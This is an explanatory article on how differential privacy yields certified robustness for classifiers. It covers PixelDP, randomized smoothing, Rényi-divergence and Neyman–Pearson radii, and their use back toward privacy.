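# Using the mathematics of differential privacy to certify how AI systems behave

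## Differential privacy and what it means to certify a model's behaviour

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on randomised computations that limits how much a small change to the input can alter the probability of any output. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in statistical databases. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since deployed it. Since 2018, machine learning researchers have also used it to prove that an attacker who can alter a model's input only slightly cannot change what the model does with it. Such a proof for one input is called a certificate, and the largest change it covers is called the certified radius.

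### Testing a model and certifying it

A small sticker on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a yield sign. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a model. Researchers usually judge a defence by running the best known attacks against it and counting how many succeed, but the count depends on the attacks as much as on the model. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) reviews the defences proposed up to that year. One group proposed distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, and another group broke it. Others argued that ordinary camera movement would spoil attacks in the real world, but somebody then built an attack that survives rotation and scaling. Later attacks broke most defences of the period, some within months of publication.

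The main defence to survive in 2018 was adversarial training, in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks on attacked images. It worked well in practice, but its theory requires finding the worst possible attack at every training step. For common networks this is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method, so Madry's group used the best attack they could run. Trying every possible alteration is also impractical. An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, and with 256 grey levels there are about 2.6 × 10²⁴ ways to alter exactly five of them.

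A certificate covers all of those changes, including ones no attacker has thought of. For a classifier f and an input x, it establishes that f(x + a) = f(x) for every alteration a of size at most L. The certifier has to choose how to measure size. The 0-norm counts the altered pixels, which suits attacks that use a sticker. The 2-norm takes the square root of the summed squared changes, which suits faint changes spread over the whole picture. An attack that fits neither measure, such as a rotation, can fall outside the certificate.

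A certificate also doesn't show that the model's answer is right. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, stresses that it guarantees only that the prediction stays constant, so a model that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign can have a valid certificate for that prediction. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

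### The guarantee on a database

A hospital that answers only questions about large groups of patients can still reveal whether one patient has a condition. Dwork and Roth (2014) give an example in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Someone asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Differential privacy prevents this by requiring the hospital to add enough random noise that any answer is about as likely with X's record as without it.

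Let M be the randomised computation. Two databases D and D′ are neighbouring inputs if they differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) offers a helpful way to interpret ε. Let S be the set of outputs that a patient fears. If δ is zero, her decision to join the database can raise or lower the probability of an output in S by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so an outcome with a 1% chance without her record has at most a 1.11% chance with it. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, which puts the bound above 100%. Applying the inequality to the opposite event lowers the bound only to 99.3%, so the guarantee gives her almost no protection.

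The δ is slack in the guarantee, often read as the probability that the ε-guarantee fails. Mironov points out that this reading doesn't distinguish between failures that weaken the protection a little and failures that reveal the secret entirely. A 2025 lecture from OpenDP, a project that builds open-source privacy software, gives an example of a secret being revealed entirely. A hospital that picks one of its n patients at random and publishes the whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. This is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

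### How much noise, and what happens to the guarantee afterwards

The noise must be scaled to the *sensitivity* of the question, which is the most the exact answer can change between neighbouring inputs. A count has sensitivity 1. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak with exponential tails) whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε gives ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, so a count at ε = 0.1 needs noise of scale 10. The Gaussian mechanism instead adds bell-curve noise whose standard deviation σ is scaled to the sensitivity measured in the 2-norm, and its δ is always greater than 0. For a count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula gives σ of about 9.7.

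*Group privacy* extends the guarantee to inputs further apart than neighbours, though the guarantee weakens as the distance grows. If δ is zero and a family of four withdraws its data together, the guarantee still holds, but with 4ε in place of ε.

*Post-processing* is the rule that nothing computed from a private output alone can weaken the guarantee. Once the noisy count is released, an analyst can round it, plot it or feed it to any program, and the same ε and δ hold. The rule no longer applies if the later program uses the raw data again.

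*Composition* covers repeated use of the same data. If one release is (ε₁, δ₁)-private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-private, the pair is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private, even when the analyst picks the second question after seeing the first answer. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total allowed privacy loss to a sum of money that a system's designer has to divide among the system's parts. A part that gets more of the budget gives more accurate answers but leaves less for the rest.

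### Rényi differential privacy

Simple addition is safe, but it overcharges, badly so for Gaussian noise. A single Gaussian mechanism satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and choosing one pair before adding throws away the rest of the curve. Mironov proposed measuring the gap between the two output distributions by their Rényi divergence. For distributions P and Q and an order α above 1,

$$D_{\alpha}(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

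The expression averages a power of the ratio between the two probabilities. A higher α puts more weight on outputs where the ratio is extreme. As α goes to infinity, only the largest ratio counts, and bounding the divergence by ε is the same as ε-differential privacy. As α falls to 1, the divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. A computation satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi differential privacy, or RDP, if the divergence between its outputs on any two neighbouring inputs is at most ε.

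For Gaussian noise the answer is short. Take two bell curves with the same σ and centres a distance L apart. Completing the square in the integral of P^α Q^(1−α) leaves exp(α(α − 1)L²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives

$$D_{\alpha}=\frac{\alpha L^{2}}{2\sigma^{2}} .$$

The distance enters squared, so twice the distance costs four times the divergence, and twice the noise brings it back down.

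RDP bounds of the same order also add up under composition, and an (α, ε)-RDP bound converts into ordinary differential privacy with parameters ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1) and δ. It is worth putting numbers in. Let the hospital answer 100 counts, each with the σ of 9.7 from above. Adding the ordinary guarantees gives ε = 50 and δ = 0.001, which is worthless. Adding the Rényi bounds and converting once at the end, with α near 5.6, gives ε of about 5.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That is still weak, but the noise is exactly the same and only the bookkeeping has changed. (Two later forms, f-differential privacy and privacy profiles, keep the whole curve and lose less still.)

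These results are well supported. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) formalizes the definition, the composition and post-processing rules, and the Gaussian value in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof.

### One input in place of the database

The inequality does not require the records to be people. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a single image as the database and its pixels as the rows. An attacker's change to the pixels then takes the place of one person's removal, and the other terms still apply.

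| Protecting a database | Certifying a model on one input |
|---|---|
| The database | One input: an image, a sentence, a prompt |
| A person's record | A pixel or a word |
| Neighbours differ in one record | Neighbours differ by a change the attacker may make |
| A noisy answer to a query | The model's answer on a noisy copy of the input |
| Nobody can tell whether X took part | No permitted change moves the answer's probability far |

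The definition works with any distance between inputs, so neighbouring inputs can be those that differ by at most L in the 2-norm, or in at most three words, instead of in one record. The choice of distance determines which attacks the certificate covers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore treats the neighbouring relation as the threat model.

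Sensitivity is trivial to calculate if the noise is added directly to the pixels. Because no processing comes before the noise, an attack of size L in the 2-norm shifts the mean of the Gaussian by exactly L, and the Rényi bound is αL²/(2σ²), where L is now the maximum attack size. Everything after the noise is post-processing, so even a network with billions of weights needs no analysis of those weights, as long as no connection carries the clean input around the noise. This is the method's main attraction, since earlier certified defences depended on a network's internal details and had trouble with large networks.

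Suppose a classifier with added noise answers "stop sign" with probability 0.9, and satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 for every change up to some size. No permitted change can raise the other labels' total probability from 0.1 to more than about 0.111, so "stop sign" keeps at least 0.889 and remains the most likely label. At ε = 5, the strongest possible guarantee is that "stop sign" keeps a probability of about 0.006, which is too low to ensure that it remains the most likely label.

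The inequality holds even if the attacker knows the network, its weights and the amount of noise, and has unlimited computing power, because it concerns the probabilities themselves and does not depend on who observes them. However, Lecuyer and colleagues list control over the random numbers among the ways to defeat the check.

Estimating that a classifier answers "stop sign" with probability 0.9 takes many noisy runs on the same image, but these runs don't use up the privacy budget. Under the composition rule, each run would use some of the budget if the runs had to keep the image secret. Here they only estimate the probability, which is a fixed number for each image, and the privacy inequality limits how far that number can move as the image changes. The estimate has sampling error, which more runs reduce.

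The two uses have different goals. A hospital wants its answers to hide something, while the user of a classifier wants the correct label not to change. Pure noise satisfies the definition perfectly in both settings but is useless in both. Dwork and Roth's warning that a smaller ε means better privacy but less accurate responses also applies to certificates, because noise strong enough to mask an attacker's change to a picture also obscures some of the picture.

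### Why private training is a different thing

Most work that applies differential privacy to machine learning concerns training. In that setting, the database is the training set, the records are the training examples, and the output is the trained model. Differential privacy guarantees that anyone who inspects the model learns little about any one example. This does not imply that the model's behaviour stays stable when someone tampers with its inputs.

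A model trained with differential privacy need not be robust to small changes in its input. Lecuyer and colleagues draw this distinction from the definitions, without an experiment, and an extreme case shows that they are right. A network whose weights come from a random number generator, and so do not depend on the training data, is perfectly private, with ε = 0, but its label can still flip when one pixel changes. The privacy guarantee covers changes to the training set, not changes to a test image. Likewise, training a classifier to cope with noisy inputs does nothing to protect the people in its training data.

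Stability under changes to the training set is itself useful against an attacker who corrupts training records. Rosenfeld treats the whole training procedure as part of the function and adds noise to the training labels, which yields certificates against an attacker who flips a limited number of labels. The input in the definition can thus be a test image, a training set or both, and a certificate is clear only if it states which it covers.

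### Where the idea came from

The link between privacy and stability predates its use on neural networks. Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, started from robust statistics, which looks for estimates that a few outliers cannot change much. In the longer draft of the paper, Dwork and Lei (2008) point out that one extreme value can move the mean of a sample arbitrarily far, while the median is much harder to move. An estimate that hardly depends on any one person's data seems a good candidate for a private one, and they built private versions of the median, the interquartile range, the trimmed mean and linear regression.

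Robust statistics guarantees stability for data from a reasonably well-behaved source, but privacy has to hold for every possible database. A procedure called propose-test-release was designed to address this difference. The algorithm proposes a bound on the sensitivity, runs a noisy test of whether the data satisfy it, and then either releases a noisy estimate or halts without one.

That work derived privacy from robustness, but certificates need the opposite direction, in which privacy makes a computation robust. Northeastern University's *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* traces both directions to Dwork and Lei, and presents the first general way to turn any algorithm that withstands corrupted data into one with pure ε-differential privacy.

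All of this concerned whole datasets. Lecuyer and colleagues applied the same argument to the pixels of a single test image. They built PixelDP, a classifier with an internal layer that adds noise, and ran it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. No published certified defence had handled ImageNet before.

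## From a privacy bound to a guaranteed prediction

PixelDP averages each label's score over many noisy runs and compares the two highest averages. If the gap between them is wide enough, the privacy inequality guarantees that altering the input by up to a chosen amount cannot change the label. Most of the engineering goes into measuring the averages and keeping the gap wide.

### What the inequality does to an average score

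A classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Noise in the network makes the scores vary from run to run, so PixelDP picks the label with the highest average score. The privacy inequality limits the probability of an event, such as "the score for 'stop sign' is above 0.6", so it doesn't apply directly to averages.

Lecuyer and colleagues close this gap with a lemma. Let A(x) be the random score of one label on image x, and let E(A(x)) be its average over the noise. If A is (ε, δ)-differentially private and stays between 0 and 1, then for any two neighbouring images x and x′

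$$\mathbb{E}(A(x))\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}(A(x'))+\delta .$$

To prove it, write the average as an integral over thresholds t, which works for any quantity between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}(A(x))=\int_0^1 \Pr[A(x)>t]\,dt .$$

The privacy inequality applies to the event that the score exceeds t, so Pr[A(x) > t] is at most e^ε Pr[A(x′) > t] + δ for every t. Integrating both sides over t from 0 to 1 gives E(A(x)) ≤ e^ε E(A(x′)) + δ, where δ is unchanged because the interval has length 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the inequality to the same threshold events.

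The lemma depends on the score having a ceiling. The δ in the definition lets a rare output become more likely than e^ε allows, and if that output could be arbitrarily large, the average could move arbitrarily far. With a ceiling of 1, the extra movement is at most δ. An early version of the PixelDP paper got the lemma wrong for outputs that can be negative. The error matters for models that predict a number but not for classifiers.

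### The test for one prediction

Suppose label k has the highest average score on x, and an attacker replaces x with x′. The lemma gives a floor for the leader's new score and a ceiling for every other label i:

$$\mathbb{E}(A_k(x'))\ge\frac{\mathbb{E}(A_k(x))-\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}},\qquad \mathbb{E}(A_i(x'))\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}(A_i(x))+\delta .$$

The label survives if the floor is above the highest ceiling. Multiplying through by e^ε gives PixelDP's condition:

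$$\mathbb{E}(A_k(x))\;>\;e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\neq k}\mathbb{E}(A_i(x))+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

The exponent is 2ε because the attacker may be able to push the leader down and the runner-up up with the same change.

When δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, e^(2ε) is about 2.72. Average scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass because 2.72 × 0.2 is about 0.54, which is less than 0.8. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 fail because 2.72 × 0.3 is about 0.82, which is more than 0.7.

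A failed test does not mean that an attack exists. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this in the standard terms, calling a certificate sound but not complete. In the failed example, the label is in fact safe. The scores add up to 1, and by the lemma, the other labels' total stays below 0.3 × e^0.5, or about 0.495, so the leader still has more than half. PixelDP's condition fails here because it bounds the two scores separately, as if both worst cases could happen at once.

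The condition also gives a certified radius. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 meet the condition as long as e^(2ε) is below 4, which means ε must be below ½ ln 4, or about 0.693. With Laplace noise of scale b on the pixels, an attack of size L in the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute changes) has ε = L/b, so the radius is about 0.693b. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and b is 0.5, no set of changes totalling less than about 0.35 can alter the label. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3 and the same noise, the radius is about 0.21.

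PixelDP's noise formula gives the standard deviation of the Laplace noise, but its radius formula takes the scale, which is smaller by a factor of √2. A reimplementation that puts the standard deviation into the radius formula makes every radius 41% too large.

For 2-norm attacks, PixelDP uses Gaussian noise, and the radius is σε/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) when the sensitivity is 1. This formula holds only for ε up to 1, so the radius can't exceed σ/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), even when the classifier's confidence is close to 100%.

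### Where the noise enters the network

Adding noise to the pixels is simplest, but the noise can also be added after the first layer. That layer is usually linear, so its sensitivity is a matrix norm. When both the attack and the layer's output are measured in the 2-norm, the sensitivity is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change to its input.

Adding the noise deeper in the network makes sensitivity harder to bound. Multiplying the sensitivities of successive layers gives a valid bound, but the bound gets looser with each layer, and some common layers don't seem to allow a useful bound at all. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early and relying on differential privacy's post-processing property to extend the guarantee through the later layers.

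They also found a way to protect a network without changing its structure. For ImageNet, they trained a small autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) with noise added after its first layer. They placed it in front of Inception-v3, a large Google classifier that was already trained, and fine-tuned Inception for 20,000 steps while keeping the autoencoder's weights fixed. This saved them from retraining the large network from scratch.

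The proof requires noise only at prediction time, but certified accuracy falls almost to zero if the network was trained without noise. Training with noise inside the network creates a different problem. If the weights before the noise layer grow a hundredfold, the noise becomes small relative to the signal and accuracy recovers, but the sensitivity also grows a hundredfold, so the stated ε no longer holds. Ordinary training tends to increase these weights because it optimizes for accuracy. To keep the sensitivity from growing, PixelDP rescales the early weights, or projects them after every training step onto matrices that cannot enlarge a change in their input.

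### Estimating the averages

Nobody can calculate the exact average score of a large noisy network. PixelDP runs the network n times and puts a confidence interval around each measured average. With K labels and confidence η, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K}{1-\eta}}$$

that holds for all the labels at once. The test then uses the lower end for the leader and the upper end for the runner-up.

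This correction can be large. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed about 300 runs. With that many runs, 10 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.10. Measured scores of 0.8 and 0.2 then count as 0.7 and 0.3, and the prediction that passed at ε = 0.5 fails.

Counting votes instead of averaging scores raised certified accuracy in the PixelDP experiments, although accuracy under actual attacks was slightly lower. Each run gives 1 to the highest-scoring label and 0 to the others, which spreads the averages further apart and allows a narrower interval. Adding noise to the input and taking a majority vote is now called randomized smoothing.

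The certificate's failure probability comes entirely from this sampling. PixelDP's condition already allows for the worst effect δ can have on an average score, so δ adds nothing to that probability. If the averages were exact, the certificate would hold with certainty even for a positive δ. The 2018 experiments could therefore use δ = 0.05, which would be dangerously high for protecting a hospital database.

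Sampling error, by contrast, can produce a certificate for an unstable label if the set of runs is unlucky. More runs make this rarer, but an attacker can make it more likely by submitting the same image repeatedly until the draws are favourable. In the threat model of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the system draws fresh noise for every query, so no random seed has to stay secret permanently.

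### The 2018 results

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets: MNIST, ImageNet, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Each network had ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 for one attack size, measured in the 2-norm, and larger sizes needed proportionally more noise. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images.

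| Attack size the network was built for | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

Protection at size 0.1 lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at about that radius was close to 60% on both. At size 1.0, the noise was so strong that the MNIST network was barely more accurate than guessing.

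A change with a 2-norm of 0.1 is very small. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture at the resolution used, it shifts each colour value by about a twentieth of one step on the usual 256-step scale. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, it shifts each value by about half a step. Concentrated in a single colour value, it could shift that value by 25 steps.

PixelDP stayed fairly accurate against a strong attack of the time, even when the perturbations were well beyond its certified radius. Under attacks of size 0.5, the unprotected ImageNet classifier fell to 11% accuracy, while the PixelDP version built for size 0.1 stayed above 60%. This result is encouraging, but it covers only a known attack, and a stronger one could lower accuracy further.

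PixelDP performed poorly against attacks measured in the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero, while Madry's adversarially trained network kept 22% accuracy. PixelDP's certificates were even weaker. An earlier certified defence had reached 91.6% accuracy on MNIST at a maximum-norm size of 0.1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a 2-norm of 2.8, but PixelDP's MNIST network certified 91.6% accuracy only up to a 2-norm of 0.19. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledged that they needed better bounds for the maximum norm.

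### What has replaced these figures

Later researchers still used noise but proved better bounds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares several bounds on CIFAR-10, using networks trained with noise. At a 1-norm radius of 1.0, PixelDP's Laplace bound certifies 33.2% of the images, a later bound for Laplace noise certifies 38.8%, and a method with uniform noise certifies 59.4%. So PixelDP's privacy bound understated how much robustness could be proved, and the choice of noise made an even larger difference.

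Other researchers dropped the noise and used Lipschitz-bounded networks, whose scores cannot change by more than a known constant times the change in the input. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show how this bound gives a certificate from a single run, with no sampling error. If the constant is 1 in the 2-norm, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), these networks and randomized smoothing are now the two leading approaches against 2-norm attacks.

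*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 0.14, with 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images. That is far better than PixelDP at a larger radius, though it took extra training images from a generative model. On ImageNet, however, its two-billion-parameter network certifies 41.2% at 0.14, whereas PixelDP reported 40% up to 0.2 with about the same accuracy on unaltered images. The main gain on ImageNet is that the new guarantee is deterministic and needs one run.

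It also requires a specially built network, which adding noise to the input does not. Hu and colleagues left out attention, the central component of current language models, because its sensitivity is hard to control.

### What a certificate means in use

An experimenter with a test set can certify the region around each original image, but a deployed system has only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. The system can certify the region around that image instead, because distance is symmetric. If the label is constant within 0.1 of the received image, and the original is within 0.1 of it, the original would have received the same label. As *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out, this guarantee holds however the attacker found the alteration.

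Some threats are asymmetric, such as an attacker who can delete words from a message but not add any. The system receives the shortened message, so its certificate must cover every original message from which the attacker could have produced it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls this set of possible originals the inverse ball.

A system can be set up to act only on certified predictions and send the rest to a person. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, PixelDP certified more than 60% of the images at a radius of 0.05, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct. An attacker can still make certification fail, so that the system abstains on an image it would have labeled correctly. Suppose the system requires a radius of 0.1, and a label is stable within 0.15 of the original image. After a change of size 0.1, the label may be guaranteed only within 0.05 of the altered image, and the system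 will then abstain. To prevent this for changes of up to 0.1, the label must be stable within at least 0.2 of the original.

A certificate also cannot show whether an attack took place. Suppose someone changes a picture of a stop sign by 1.0, and the classifier answers "yield" with a certified radius of 0.2. The certificate is valid, but the original picture lies outside that radius. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes much certification "security theater". They also warn that published certificates help attackers by revealing which regions not to search, and would show certificates only to trusted users.

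The criticism by Cullen and colleagues is a fair warning to anyone who reads "certified" as "safe". It does not weaken the mathematical guarantee, and they accept that the label stays the same if an attacker stays within the radius. But the method does not keep an attacker within that radius. Assuming that an attacker will stay there requires a separate justification, such as a physical limit on what the attacker can change.

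### From robustness back to privacy

If many inputs give the same label, the label reveals little about which one someone submitted. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to turn a certificate into a privacy guarantee for the person making a query. An input has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the label is the same for every input within distance R of it.

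Suppose an observer sees the label and must guess whether it came from the real input or a neighbour within R. If both inputs give the same label, the observer has a 50% chance of being right. The labels differ with probability at most α, so even if the observer is always right in those cases, the overall chance of a correct guess is at most ½ + α/2, or 50.5% for α = 0.01.

This guarantee protects something different from private training, which hides the training records. Ordinary differential privacy applies one ε to every input, whereas here the radius depends on the input. A person whose record lies near the border between two labels therefore gets little protection.

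Jin and colleagues tried it on a classifier that flags patients as high-risk. Their attacker knew everything about a patient except age, saw a positive label, and searched for the ages consistent with that label. The median range of possible ages was 23.5 years without protection. The strongest noise widened it to about 30 years, a modest gain given that accuracy fell from 100% to 84%.

Smoothing worked better against model inversion, in which an attacker repeatedly adjusts an artificial image to recover what a face classifier learned about a person. It cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 21% and kept 98.4% accuracy. Private training cut the success rate to 17%, but accuracy fell to 61.7%. Neither defence had a proof behind it in this comparison, because the private training runs had ε above three million, where the formal guarantee is meaningless, and the smoothed classifier answered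 every query whether or not it had a certificate. Smoothing did little to stop an attacker from training a copy of the model on its answers, except by making the original less accurate.

A classifier's robustness can also help predict how useful data will be after someone adds noise to protect it. In local differential privacy, people randomise their own data before sending it to a service they don't trust. In *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, Zheng and Hu derive a lower bound on how often the classifier will give the same answer on the noisy data as on the true data. The bound is roughly the probability that the noisy data stays within the region where the label is constant.

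In the simplest example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, the true value is 0.5, and the classifier assigns the same label to every value from 0.2 to 0.8. With Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, the noisy input stays within that range with probability 1 − e^(−0.3ε). This probability is about 0.45 at ε = 2 and reaches 0.8 only near ε = 5.4, which leaves almost no privacy. A different mechanism, which concentrates its output near the true value, raises the probability at ε = 2 to about 0.85. The calculation lets a designer compare mechanisms without rerunning the classifier for each setting.

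Zheng and Hu usually find the stable region by testing random points in it, so the result isn't a worst-case certificate. Random testing is more reasonable here than in security, because no attacker chooses the noise. It is still not quite a proof, since the test points are spread evenly, unlike the privacy noise. Predictions came close to measured accuracy for simple classifiers with two sensitive inputs, such as age and body mass index. For 49-pixel images of digits, they were far too low, because the bound multiplies one probability per pixel. Even with the best mechanism, the bound hardly rose until ε passed 4 for each pixel, which adds up to 196 for the whole image.

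## Tighter bounds from Rényi divergence and hypothesis testing

PixelDP's certificates were small partly because its proof gave loose bounds. Within about a year, two other groups proved much larger radii for the same procedure (Gaussian noise, then a vote over many noisy copies), without changing the network or the noise. The later result is the best possible without knowing more about the model than how often it gives each answer.

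Suppose a classifier sees noisy copies of an image, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value. It answers "stop sign" on 90% of the copies and "yield" on 10%. An attacker can change the image by L in the 2-norm. The table shows how large L can be while the proof still rules out a win for "yield". It also shows this limit for a closer vote and a more lopsided one.

| Vote shares of the two labels | (ε, δ)-differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Exact radius |
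|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.06σ | 0.20σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.39σ | 1.03σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |

These figures assume that the certifier knows the vote shares exactly. In practice sampling error makes all of them smaller.

### The radius from one (ε, δ) pair

PixelDP certifies a label if its share p₁ exceeds e^(2ε)p₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ, where p₂ is the runner-up's share. For an attack of size L, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives δ = 1.25 exp(−σ²ε²/(2L²)), and holds for ε up to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, combined the two and solved for the largest attack:

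$$R=\max_{0<\varepsilon\le 1}\;\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\dfrac{1.25\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})}{p_1-e^{2\varepsilon}p_2}}}$$

where ε must also be small enough to keep p₁ − e^(2ε)p₂ positive. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1 the best choice is ε ≈ 0.94, which goes with δ ≈ 0.069 and gives R ≈ 0.39σ. The δ of 0.05 from the 2018 experiments gives nearly the same radius. The limit on ε caps R at 0.57σ.

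Some of the loss comes from the formula for δ, which is a convenient upper bound. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the exact value. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Then

$$\delta=\Phi\!\left(\frac{L}{2\sigma}-\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{L}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{L}{2\sigma}-\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{L}\right).$$

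With L = 0.39σ and ε = 0.94, the exact δ is about 0.0016, roughly 40 times smaller than the 0.069 that PixelDP must use.

The rest of the loss comes from PixelDP's test, which bounds the two shares separately. The test stops certifying at L = 0.39σ, where its lower bound for "stop sign" and its upper bound for "yield" meet at 0.325, but both shares can't be 0.325 because they have to add up to 1.

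### The Rényi radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared the divergence an attacker can produce by changing the image with the divergence needed to overturn the vote.

An attack of size L moves the noisy images apart by αL²/(2σ²) in Rényi divergence of order α. By post-processing, the votes on the two images can't be further apart than that. To overturn a vote of 0.9 to 0.1, the attacker has to bring it at least to a tie. The nearest such vote is 0.5 to 0.5, and at order 2 its divergence from the original vote is

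$$\ln\!\left(\frac{0.5^2}{0.9}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.1}\right)\approx 1.02 .$$

At order 2, an attack of size L produces a Rényi divergence of L²/σ². The attacker can't reach a tie if L is below √1.02 σ, or about 1.01σ. Every order α above 1 gives a valid radius in this way, so the certifier can use the largest, which is 1.03σ at α ≈ 1.46.

With more than two labels, the nearest tie equalises the top two and leaves the others in proportion. Li and colleagues' general result is that the label is safe if

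$$L^2\;\le\;\sup_{\alpha>1}\;-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\,\ln\!\left(1-p_1-p_2+2m\right),$$

where m is a kind of average of the two leading shares:

$$m=\left(\frac{p_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^{1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

(The appendix in which Cohen and colleagues restate this formula has a misprint: the outer exponent appears as 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α).)

This bound avoids both sources of looseness in PixelDP. It uses the exact Gaussian divergence, without a convenient constant like 1.25, and treats the vote as a whole, so the leader's loss has to match the runner-up's gain. The same comparison works for outputs other than labels, such as maps of which pixels influenced a decision.

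The Rényi bound is loose because it compares noisy images rather than the labels the classifier gives them. A noisy image contains many clues about whether the attacker altered the original, and the label preserves few of them. For an attack of size 1.28σ, the Rényi divergence of order 1.46 between the noisy versions of the original and attacked images is 1.20. A tied vote requires a divergence of only 0.78, so the bound can't certify that the attack will fail. The exact analysis shows that no attack smaller than 1.28σ can overturn this vote, whatever the classifier.

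### The exact radius

Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst-case classifier, the one that answers "stop sign" least often after the attack among all classifiers that give that answer on 90% of the noisy copies of the original image.

Each possible noisy picture has one probability density under the original image's noise and another under the altered image's noise. The worst-case classifier assigns "stop sign" to pictures that make up 90% of the first distribution and as little as possible of the second. To build it, we sort the pictures by the ratio of the second density to the first and label them "stop sign", starting with the lowest ratio, until they make up 90% of the first distribution. Any swap that keeps the 90% would replace pictures with others of equal or higher ratio, so it cannot lower the probability of "stop sign" after the attack. This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson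 lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the most powerful statistical test between two hypotheses.

For Gaussian noise the ratio takes a simple form. If the attack adds a vector a of length L to the image x, the ratio at a noisy picture z is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{a\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{L^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attack. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, with "stop sign" on the near side and "yield" on the far side. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, the boundary has to be 1.28σ from the image. An attack of size L moves the image toward it and leaves "stop sign" with a share of Φ(1.28 − L/σ). At L = 1.28σ the image reaches the boundary and the vote is tied.

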